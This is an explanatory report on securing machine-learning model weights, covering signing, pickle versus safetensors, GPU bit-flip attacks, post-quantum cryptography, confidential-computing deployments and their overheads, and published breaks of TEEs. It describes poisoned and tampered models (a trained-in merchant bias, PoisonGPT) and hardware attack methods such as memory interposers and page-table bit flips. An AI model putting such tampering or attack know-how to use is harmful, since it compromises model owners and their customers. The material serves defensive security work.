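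Anyone who steals a private signing key can sign a tampered model. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by using keys that last only minutes. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the signer's email address or account to a new public key, and the signer's software signs the manifest, then discards the private key. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, which the signer can search for signatures that someone else has made in its name. The log shows publicly that a signing took place, so a company that wants to keep a model's existence quiet may prefer to use its own keys.

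To verify a model, the recipient has to specify whose signature to expect. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires both the claimed identity and the identity provider. Accepting any valid signature would provide almost no protection, since an attacker can open an account and sign a tampered model under their own name.

### Pickle and safetensors

The bank should verify the signature before it opens the file, because opening some model files can run hidden code. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these instructions can call functions, with arguments stored in the file. Rebuilding a table of weights needs only harmless functions, but an attacker can add a call to one that runs operating-system commands. The attacker's command runs while the model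 loads, and the model may then work normally.

Attackers have used this method. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave a remote attacker control of the machine that loaded it. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has by default limited the functions a pickle file can call. A few months later its developers disclosed that attackers could get around the same restriction in earlier versions.

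A safetensors file contains no instructions to execute. It starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each table of weights. The rest of the file is the weights. The loader reads the header and copies the weights into memory. A bug in the loader could still cause trouble. The model's folder may also contain separate Python scripts that run if the user allows them, so the signature needs to cover the whole folder. Safetensors also cannot remove harmful behaviour that someone has trained into the weights.

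### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature confirms that a model's files are the ones its creators signed, but the creators may have missed a problem before signing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore slightly overstates what a signature can do when it describes the goal of signing as confirming that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". If an employee slips mislabelled payments into the bank's training data so that the model trusts one merchant, the bank will sign the resulting model and every signature check will pass.

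PoisonGPT is a well-known demonstration of tampering with a published model. In 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company then uploaded the edited model under a name one letter different from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. On a standard test, the edited model's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the change. Google (2023) argued that with signatures, such a model would either fail verification or lead investigators to whoever signed it. Signatures help only if the person downloading the model knows which signer to expect, and someone who overlooks a changed letter in the developer's name might overlook it in the signer's name too.

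An old model with a genuine signature can also be dangerous. Suppose fraudsters have learned to get past the fraud model a bank used last year. If an intruder replaces the current model with the old one, the old one will pass the signature check because the bank signed it. The bank therefore needs a list of the versions it currently accepts.

People can use signed records of how a model was built to answer some of the remaining questions. Google recommends SLSA, a specification for describing how software was produced. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, also aims for tamper-proof records about models. Such a record could show which training script and dataset the bank used. It would help investigators trace the mislabelled payments afterwards, but somebody would still have to notice that the labels were wrong.

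### Bit flips in GPU memory

A signature check verifies the file only when it is loaded, so an attacker may still change the weights later. In 2025, *GPUHammer* damaged models this way by flipping bits in GPU memory. The attacker shared a GPU with the victim and found memory cells that flipped easily, then freed the block of memory containing one of them. The victim's program loaded its model into that block.

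The researchers tried this on five image-recognition models, moving each model around in memory up to 50 times, which took about 30 minutes per model. One flipped bit cut average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, about what random guessing among the 1,000 categories would score (0.1%). On average, eight attempts were enough to eliminate more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

Error-correcting memory stops this attack by storing extra bits that let it repair errors, but it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. Some owners leave it off for these reasons, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out such GPUs with error correction disabled by default.

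In *GPUBreach*, the attacker flipped a bit in a page table, the index that records which parts of GPU memory belong to which program, and could then read and write all of the GPU's memory. The researchers used this access to replace one branch instruction in an NVIDIA mathematics library. Accuracy on the same five image models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Because the weights were unchanged, checking them would not have revealed the attack. Finding the right instruction among 5,436 took less than two hours. The researchers also used their control of the GPU to take over the host computer.

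That attack assumed that error correction was off. In September 2026, *GPUThor* showed an attack that works with it on. On four types of NVIDIA workstation GPU, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*. Error correction on these GPUs can repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but with three it can miss the error or change the wrong bit. With error correction on, the attack crashed the GPU about once an hour. The researchers also took over the host computer, after four days of preparation and an attack that lasted under two minutes. They did not measure the effect on a model's accuracy, but someone with that much control could read or edit any weights on the machine.

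These results apply mainly to workstation GPUs. Neither *GPUHammer* nor *GPUThor* produced flips on the tested GPUs that had high-bandwidth memory, the type used in most large data-centre processors. A bank that rents a cheaper card and shares it with strangers is therefore more exposed than one that uses H100s. Giving each customer a whole GPU, or a separate section of its memory, should also stop attacks that depend on sharing a memory bank with the victim. Lin and colleagues list the effect of this separation on the page-table attack as unknown.

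### Edits by malicious code on the host

An intruder with administrator rights on the server can change the model in memory directly, and much more precisely than by flipping bits electrically. In a fraud model made of decision trees, he might find the branch for one merchant and change its risk score from 0.97 to 0.02. The model's overall accuracy would hardly change, and the signature on the file on disk would still be valid.

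The bank can look for such edits by hashing the weights in memory every few minutes and comparing the result with a hash taken just after loading. It can also send the model test payments whose correct scores it already knows. The table shows which changes each defence would detect.

| Change | Signature check at loading | Error-correcting memory | Repeated hashing of weights in memory | Test payments |
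|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the stored file after signing | Yes | No | No | If their scores change |
| The model was already flawed when the owner signed it | No | No | No | If a test triggers the flaw |
| One bit flips in a block of weights | No | Yes, and repairs it | Yes | If their scores change |
| Three bits flip in a block of weights | No | Not reliably | Yes | If their scores change |
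| An attacker alters the GPU's code | No | No, but may block the flip that gave access | No | If their scores change |
| Malicious code on the host edits the weights | No | No | Yes, unless it also alters the check | If their scores change |

Test payments would quickly expose the damage in *GPUHammer* and *GPUBreach*, because every score would become unreliable, but they would probably miss an edit that affects one merchant. Repeated hashing would find that edit, but an intruder with administrator rights could modify the hashing program so that it always reports a match. The check therefore has to run somewhere the intruder cannot reach, such as a trusted execution environment. Cryptographic proofs that the right model produced a given score are another option, but they require much more computation.

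### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

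Quantum computers could eventually break today's public-key cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography replaces it with methods designed to resist them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to these methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they previously expected. US federal agencies have until 2030, five years earlier than their previous deadline, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

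The weight file is encrypted with AES, which is symmetric, so its encryption does not depend on public-key methods. Key management services usually wrap the data key with a symmetric master key as well. Public-key methods are used in three places. An owner may wrap the data key with a recipient's public key, for example when sending a model to a customer. The server and the key service use public-key methods to set up the encrypted connection in step 4. Signatures on models, certificates and software updates also rely on them.

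The connection in step 4 matters because it carries the unwrapped data key. Suppose a spy copies the encrypted model today and records the traffic between the server and the key service. He cannot read either one yet. If he can break the connection's public-key method in five years, he will recover the data key from the recording and decrypt the model. The bank cannot prevent this by later changing its master key or re-encrypting its own copy, because the spy already has the old copy and the recording. Security engineers call this approach "harvest now, decrypt later". *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) reports a 2 December warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

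How much an owner should worry depends on how long the model needs to stay secret. A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca compares three periods:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the owner will take to switch methods, and z is how many years remain until someone can break the current ones. If the inequality holds, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret. If a bank's fraud model is worthless after two years and the bank needs three years to switch, the model is at risk when z is less than five. Nobody outside the small group with access to the December findings can currently estimate z well.

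The computer scientist Steven Bellovin argues in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that most people have less to fear from this than the NSA, which wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. Fraud models become outdated much sooner. But a model may have memorised customers' records, which can remain sensitive after the model is outdated, and a training method may stay useful longer than any one set of weights.

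### What a move to post-quantum standards changes

If the weights are already encrypted using AES with a 256-bit key, the owner can leave them as they are. The best known general quantum attack would reduce the key to roughly the strength of a 128-bit one, which is still too strong to break. However, the owner must replace the method that sets up connections and any public-key wrapping of data keys. Valsorda advises starting with connections, because every recording made under the old method could become readable later. NIST (2026) similarly recommends prioritizing high-risk and critical systems.

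A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main new standards for setting up keys and for signatures. Anthropic said the result was not a practical break but left it "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. Bellovin thinks the result has little immediate practical relevance, and NIST assessed the work and remains confident in its standards. An owner who wants a hedge can use a hybrid connection, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

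A stronger cryptographic algorithm cannot protect a key that an attacker can read from memory. Lin and colleagues also attacked an NVIDIA library that runs ML-KEM on GPUs. The private key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, yet they recovered it in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

Signatures carry a different risk, because a forged signature does damage only while someone still accepts it. Once a signature method fails, an attacker can sign a tampered model in the bank's name. The bank then has to re-sign its current models with a post-quantum method and configure every server to reject the old method. Any server that still accepts an old key will load the forged model. Sigstore users also depend on Sigstore to upgrade its certificates and public log. An ML-DSA signature takes up less than 5 kilobytes, so file size is not an obstacle. Most of the work is likely to be finding every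 program that checks a signature.

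## How does confidential computing protect a model while it runs, and what does it cost?

Confidential computing keeps decrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the server's operator can't read them. The model's owner can then let someone else run it without giving them a readable copy. This protection lowers a server's output by a few percent with well-tuned software, but the loss can be a third with standard software.

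### Running a closed model on a customer's servers

Suppose an AI company licenses a closed language model to the bank. The bank wants to run it in its own data centre so that customers' records never leave, and the AI company does not want the bank to be able to copy the weights. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI processors, has published a reference architecture for this situation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by a security company and an AI laboratory, describes a similar design and goes further into what could go wrong. (Inference means running a trained model to get answers.)

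The bank runs the model in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a complete computer, with its own operating system, that runs as software on a physical one. Normally the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can read everything inside them. Two processor features, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, prevent this by encrypting the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. The deployment then works as follows:

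1. The AI company encrypts the weights and sends them to the bank. It also supplies a guest image, a file containing the operating system and the software that will run the model. The image contains no secrets, so the bank gains nothing by taking it apart.
2. The AI company records the image's measurement, a set of hashes that identifies this exact software and its start-up settings, and adds it to a list of approved measurements.
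3. The bank's staff start the image as a confidential virtual machine and assign it a GPU in confidential mode. The hardware measures the software as it loads.
4. The virtual machine collects two attestation reports. The main processor signs one, which contains the measurement. The GPU signs the other with a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacturing.
5. The virtual machine sends both reports to the AI company's key service, which checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the approved list. It also checks that the reports include a random number it has just issued, so that nobody can reuse old ones.
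6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's data key with a public key contained in the report and sends it back. Only the virtual machine that produced the report has the matching private key.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted channel.

In the design described in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the key service can forward the evidence to verification services run by NVIDIA and Intel rather than do all the checking itself. The exchange usually happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay individual requests, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

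### Whom the parties still have to trust

The bank's administrators can no longer read the weights through the operating system or the hypervisor, but other people and companies could still undermine the protection. The table combines the roles in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* with risks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list.

| Stage | Whom the parties have to trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
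| Building the guest image | The AI company and its software suppliers | Hidden code copies the bank's records, or a bug lets the bank extract the weights |
| Starting the virtual machine | The bank's platform staff, but only to start it properly and keep it running | They switch it off or block its network |
| Producing the reports | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | A flawed chip or a stolen signing key lets someone forge a report |
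| Releasing the key | Whoever controls the key service and the approved list | An administrator approves malicious software |
| Answering requests | The authors of the inference software | The software logs customers' records or leaks weights |

The guest image is probably the hardest part to agree on, because it handles both the weights and the bank's records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit its source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same code gets an identical file. Otherwise, whoever compiles the image could add something the others did not audit. NVIDIA thinks signed software, measurements and agreed rules for networking and logging are normally enough, and suggests source review mainly for deployments that need high assurance. The bank has more reason to want the stricter approach, since the AI company supplies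 the image. A matching measurement, like a valid signature, does not rule out a serious bug.

The protection also depends on where the key service runs. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice because it may already support attestation. But an intruder who can edit the service's access rules can bypass the TEE, and technically so can the provider. The AI company can avoid this by running a key service on its own machine, but it is difficult to build one that protects its keys and checks attestation reports correctly. The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this.

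Old guest images are a weak point, just as old signed models are. If the AI company fixes a bug in the image but leaves the old measurement on the approved list, the bank could start the old image, obtain the key legitimately and use the bug to extract the weights. The key service must also refuse to release the key to any virtual machine running in debug mode, because an administrator can inspect its memory.

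NVIDIA says its design does not protect against side channels (clues such as timing or power use) or physical attack, and researchers have broken TEEs using both. Physical attack especially concerns the AI company here because the bank owns the building and the machines.

### How the GPU joins the protected area

A confidential virtual machine protects only the main processor's memory, but a large model does most of its arithmetic on GPUs, which cannot read that encrypted memory directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual solution. The driver, the software that controls the GPU, encrypts each piece of data and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can see. The GPU fetches the encrypted data from there and decrypts it into its own memory. Both ends count the messages, so decryption fails if an attacker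 records a message and sends it again.

The GPU's hardware blocks outside access to a protected region of its memory. Confidential mode also disables the chip's debugging port and any path from the server's remote-management controller to a customer's data. NVIDIA's confidential set-ups assign whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, which rules out attacks such as *GPUBreach* that depend on sharing a GPU.

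The weights are unencrypted in an H100's memory, so their secrecy depends on this isolation. Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper design, encrypts GPU memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that it does. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026), who tested both generations, describe the memory as unencrypted. Tapping it would be difficult either way, because the memory chips share a package with the processor.

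Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links called NVLink. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs don't encrypt this traffic, so NVIDIA assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine and treats the switch chips between them as trusted. Blackwell encrypts the links for up to eight GPUs, so the switches no longer need to be trusted.

Some models are too large to fit in the memory of eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200, a Blackwell GPU. Eight B200s hold about 1.46 terabytes, slightly less than the 1.56-terabyte download of Kimi K3. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and NVIDIA says its confidential computing covers the whole rack. According to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*,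 the system is now in production and encrypts data on its high-speed links. None of the cost studies discussed below tested this system.

Many accelerators, including NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100, have no confidential mode. An owner can still attach such a chip to a confidential virtual machine, but data travels to the chip unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this setup is not fully secure. The setup also needs other safeguards, such as isolated memory on the chip and a way to switch off the chip's debugging features.

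A company considering Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips should therefore check whether the chip encrypts its own connections and signs its own attestation report, or whether the protection covers only the server around it. Amazon's Nitro System, for example, is designed to give Amazon's operators no access to customers' virtual machines, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed that claim. But Nitro does not give the model's owner a signed report from the accelerator.

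### The Weight Custody Manifest

In the deployment above, the AI company largely loses control of the model when it releases the key, because the virtual machine can keep running the model until somebody stops it. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open specification called Weight Custody Manifest that addresses this loss of control.

The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The key exchange closely resembles steps 4 to 6. The main addition is that permission expires. The virtual machine must renew it on a set schedule or stop answering requests and erase its key. An AI company could use this to cut off a customer whose contract has ended or whose software has become unsafe. A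 shared format would also save each pair of companies from inventing its own rules.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. Outsiders can reproduce much less. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the public demonstration runs in a single ordinary program with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying 91 tests check the logic of the rules but don't cryptographically verify GPUs.

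The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's own platform chief, is fairly open about these limits. It describes the tests as a self-test, not independent certification, and notes that marking a program as "expired" does not show that the key has gone from memory. The renewal rule also needs a reliable clock, presumably one that the customer cannot turn back. Even a complete implementation would have trouble stopping an attacker who has extracted a signing key from a chip, because reports signed with that key look genuine.

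### What the speed tests found

Researchers measure how much confidential mode slows a model mainly by its effect on throughput, the number of tokens a system produces per second for all its users together, and latency, the time one user waits. Results for language models vary widely, partly because the studies tested different systems. For example, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single H100 from Google Cloud, while Asad and Grunseid used up to eight B200s in their own tuned set-up.

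| Study | Hardware | Software and load | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s, Intel host | Tuned SGLang, 32 requests at once | 1.5% to 3.6% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, Intel host | Standard SGLang, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% less throughput |
| NVIDIA | B300s, Intel host | Tuned SGLang, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput |
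| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s, Intel host | Standard vLLM, 1 to 32 requests at once | 49% to 118% more time between tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100, Intel host | Two models, requests arriving at a fixed rate | 21% to 28% higher average latency, 15% to 17% less throughput |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100, AMD host | vLLM, one small model, various batch sizes | 4% to 8% less throughput |

SGLang and vLLM are two widely used programs for serving language models. The B300 is a later Blackwell GPU.

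Several of these authors have a commercial interest in the result. NVIDIA sells the chips, Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Intel supported the work of Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models in TEEs for its customers, so their poor results for standard software are fairly credible. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance in its headline, but the average loss over its 14 test settings was about 4%.

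### Why the results differ so much

The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost normal speed in confidential mode. Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

The main processor directs the GPU by sending it many small jobs. In confidential mode each job has to pass through an encrypted command channel, which increased the time per job from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds on Asad and Grunseid's B200. The cost of producing one round of tokens is therefore roughly:

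added time per round ≈ number of jobs × 12 microseconds

They tested this with a 9-billion-parameter language model on standard vLLM. Each round generated one token for each of eight users and needed about 185 jobs, so the formula predicts an extra 2.2 milliseconds per round. The measured time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28. Each round took 50% longer, so throughput fell by a third.

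Batching, or serving many users in the same round, makes this delay a smaller share of each round. A larger batch takes longer to calculate but needs about the same number of jobs. If the batch grew until a round normally took 15 milliseconds, the same 2.28 milliseconds would add only 15%. Verma and Drean saw this pattern on eight B300s, where the added time between tokens fell from 118% with one short request to 49% with 32 long ones.

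Software can remove most of this slowdown, for example by recording a sequence of GPU jobs and replaying it with a single command. In Asad and Grunseid's simplified test program, confidential mode made each round take 2.41 times as long without this method and 1.04 times as long with it.

Another delay occurs when the main processor copies each new token back from the GPU. Normally the processor prepares the next round during the copy. In confidential mode, standard SGLang waits for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle and explains the 34% to 39% loss in the table. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. SGLang's standard release did not include this fix at the time of the test, so a buyer should check for it before relying on a low overhead figure.

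Future hardware should reduce this overhead further. A standard called TDISP lets a GPU exchange encrypted data directly with the virtual machine, without the bounce buffer. Blackwell supports it in principle, but the main processor, firmware and drivers must support it too.

Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up with software. When several GPUs share one model, they may have to combine partial results after every layer. On four B200s, confidential mode cut the bandwidth of these links by 10% to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Batching helps less here because each additional user adds traffic. Using fewer GPUs reduces the loss from confidential mode. With a model of 229 billion parameters, the loss was about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, and the four GPUs still produced 94% as many tokens as the eight.

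The performance loss also depends on the length of the answers, because the GPUs exchange far more data while processing a prompt than while generating each token. For the same model on eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14.4% with 256-token answers to 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. A service that processes long documents and returns one-word answers will therefore probably have a larger loss than the headline figures.

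Link encryption seems to explain only part of this slowdown, although Asad and Grunseid give it as the cause. Verma and Drean measured an extra delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which does not encrypt its links. Much of the delay for small messages therefore seems to come from setting up each exchange in confidential mode. Blackwell also loses a feature that lets the switch chips add up partial results, because the switches are outside the protected area and cannot read the data.

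The two H100 studies used one GPU each, so traffic between GPUs cannot explain the gap between their results. Wang and colleagues overloaded their GPU, which explains part of the gap. They sent the smaller model 10 requests a second, although the same GPU completed at most about 1.5 a second in their separate capacity test. Even without confidential mode, requests waited an average of 280 seconds for their first token. Most of the measured latency was therefore probably queueing, which magnifies the effect of any lost capacity, so users of a lightly loaded service should not expect the same percentage increase in latency.

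Wang and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 15% to 17%, still well above the 4% to 8% that Chrapek and colleagues measured. The cause of the remaining gap is unclear because the studies used different main processors, models and software versions, and Wang and colleagues did not record which operations took the extra time.

### A capacity example

Suppose a service needs 100 GPUs at its busiest hour without confidential mode. If confidential mode cuts each GPU's throughput by a fraction L, the service needs:

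GPUs required = 100 / (1 − L)

The table assumes a rental price of $3 per GPU per hour, or about $26,000 a year.

| Throughput loss | GPUs required | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (tuned software on Blackwell) | 104 | $105,000 |
| 17.5% (larger model in the H100 study under TDX) | 122 | $578,000 |
| 35% (standard software on Blackwell) | 154 | $1.4 million |

Tuning the software would save this service about $1.3 million a year, enough to pay for several engineers. A service that needs two GPUs would save almost nothing and might do better to rent from a provider that has already tuned its software.

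Wang and colleagues report a throughput gap of 21.1% for their larger model because they divide the difference by the throughput with confidential computing. Dividing by the throughput without it gives 17.5%. Their figure measures the extra capacity a service has to buy, which is useful for planning, but it makes the gap look worse than it should beside the percentages in other studies.

Extra GPUs make up for lost throughput, but they do not speed up a single request. If a neural fraud model needed 100 jobs to score a payment, confidential mode would add about 1.2 milliseconds. That is less than a typical network delay, but twice the 0.6 milliseconds quoted earlier for scoring a payment with decision trees.

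The bank could run those decision trees on a main processor and avoid the GPU costs. Chrapek and colleagues found that TDX cut the throughput of language models on a single Intel processor by 5% to 11%. The loss was 12% to 24% when a model used two processors, partly because the hardware encrypts data moving between them. For small batches, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a rented Intel processor.

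### Training in confidential mode

Confidential computing slows training more than well-tuned inference, because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every training step. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s and lost 10% and 12% of throughput. With 8-bit numbers the loss was 19%, because the arithmetic took less time but some of the communication did not.

Verma and Drean reported higher losses, from 18% to 32%. The loss was smallest when they retrained all of a model's weights and largest when they trained only a small set of added weights. Training only the added weights needs less arithmetic per step but almost as much coordination, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

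Revolut's two-week training run would take about 15.6 days if it lost 10% of its speed and 20.6 days if it lost 32%. Both figures are probably too low. Revolut used 32 GPUs, which would normally occupy four servers, and confidential mode blocks direct network transfers between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to pass through the main processors at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 3 gigabytes per second by this route, compared with 40 normally. None of the training tests here covered more than one server, so they are weak evidence about frontier models, which train on thousands of GPUs.

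If an owner trains a model outside a TEE and encrypts the weights afterwards, readable copies exist on ordinary servers for a time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying those copies as soon as the encrypted version is ready, or training inside a TEE from the start. The first option may be enough for the bank, because its own staff build the model and already have access to the data.

### Costs other than speed

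Confidential mode makes faults harder to diagnose. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing, and its kernel-profiling tools stop working for the same reason. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU's usual timers could return negative values. The bad timings also slowed the software, which uses those timers to choose the fastest version of each calculation, so they had to switch it to another clock. NVIDIA offers a development mode with the counters on, but the key service should not release real weights to a machine in that mode.

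Operators also get less information. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* says that logs should identify the failed component and the type of error but contain no prompts, answers, keys or model data. If the model gives the bank a strange answer, the bank's engineers cannot look inside the virtual machine, and the AI company's engineers cannot see the customer's question unless the bank shares it.

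The other overheads are minor. On a B200, confidential mode reserves about 700 megabytes of memory and does not increase power use. Loading a model takes longer, because encrypted transfers to each GPU run at about 10 gigabytes per second instead of more than 50. The bank's 2-gigabyte fraud model would still load in a fifth of a second, but the slower transfers would noticeably delay a service that keeps swapping large models in and out.

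Maintenance is likely to be the larger burden. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* makes the model provider responsible for securing the guest image. Every update to the image changes its measurement, so the AI company has to approve the new version before the bank can use it and then remove the old one from the list. The bank also needs the key service whenever it restarts a server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs a key, at least for especially risky models. This gives attackers less time to reach it, but someone may have to bring it back online when a server crashes at night.

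## How has confidential computing been broken?

A TEE is supposed to guarantee a model's owner that the server's operator can't read the protected memory, that the memory holds whatever the protected software last wrote there, that the attestation report accurately describes that software, and that the owner's connection leads to the machine that produced the report. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers demonstrated attacks that broke all four guarantees on commercial products. Most of these attacks require control of the server's software, and some also require brief physical access to the hardware, but a TEE is meant to protect against people with that kind of control.

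### Reading encrypted memory

Anyone who taps the wires to a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory should see only noise. But the encryption in Intel's and AMD's server processors is deterministic, which means that the same value stored at the same address always produces the same scrambled pattern. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, write it as:

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a)

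Here v is the value, a is its address, T turns the address into a mask, P is the encryption step and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The result, c, travels to memory. Apart from v and a, nothing in the formula changes between writes, so the same value at the same address always produces the same c. If a program stores 0, then 1, then 0 again at one address, an eavesdropper sees pattern A, pattern B and pattern A. He can't decrypt either pattern directly, but he knows that the first and third values match. If only a few values are possible, he can often work out which pattern stands for which value.

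Intel accepted this weakness to protect more memory. On desktop chips, its older SGX technology, which isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, used encryption that varied with every write, but it protected only 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte.

TEE.fail, an attack made public in October 2025, exploits the repeated patterns. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but this team spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts and assembled them with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The device could record only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so the attackers also needed control of the operating system to move the data they wanted onto that channel.

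Researchers stole an attestation key from an Intel server by watching its encrypted memory reads. To sign with the key, a program processes a secret number in small pieces and reads one table entry for each piece. Each entry has a recognisable encrypted pattern, so the researchers could tell which entries the program read and work out the number. They needed only one signature to recover the key, and Intel's own checks rated the server as fully up to date.

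With the key, the team could sign reports for software running without protection. That would defeat the key service in the earlier example, where an AI company installs its model on the bank's servers. An attacker could send the service a forged report containing an approved measurement and his own public key, receive the model's data key, and decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. This would work even if the server he tampered with had never run the model.

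Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's checks while running GPU programs outside any TEE. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel report, so they did not have to break the GPU. The attack worked on applications including a front end for a language model, whose users would have believed that the hardware was protecting their questions.

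An attack on Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, exposed the whole network's data by breaking one server, because every participating server held the same master key in an SGX enclave. An AI company that sends identical weights to fifty customers has the same problem, because it loses the model if any one customer breaks the enclave protecting it.

AMD's newest processors have an option called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted contents of memory. It doesn't protect the wires between the processor and memory, so Chuang and colleagues were still able to extract signing keys from a confidential virtual machine with the interposer. They report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, partly because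 Intel has already discontinued the version of SGX that resisted this kind of attack.

### Passing off old memory as new

Varying the encryption would not by itself guarantee freshness, meaning that memory holds the latest value written to it. If an attacker prevents a new value from reaching memory, the processor later reads and decrypts the old one without detecting a problem, because the encrypted data doesn't show when it was written.

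De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer that introduces an error into a write command, so the memory module discards the command, and then suppresses the resulting alert to the processor. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, not counting research or assembly labour. The device runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install. Earlier interposers for this type of memory were bulky and had to slow the server down, which made them easier to notice.

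On Intel TDX, the team used dropped writes to corrupt the tables that control which memory each virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted firmware normally clears a new page of these tables before using it. The attackers dropped the clearing write, so the page kept old contents that they had prepared. This worked every time and let their own virtual machine reach any physical address.

In one test, researchers switched another user's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so it would take two attempts on average. They then restored the original settings, and the victim's machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. An optional TDX mode with cryptographic integrity checks blocks this attack, but not the one described next.

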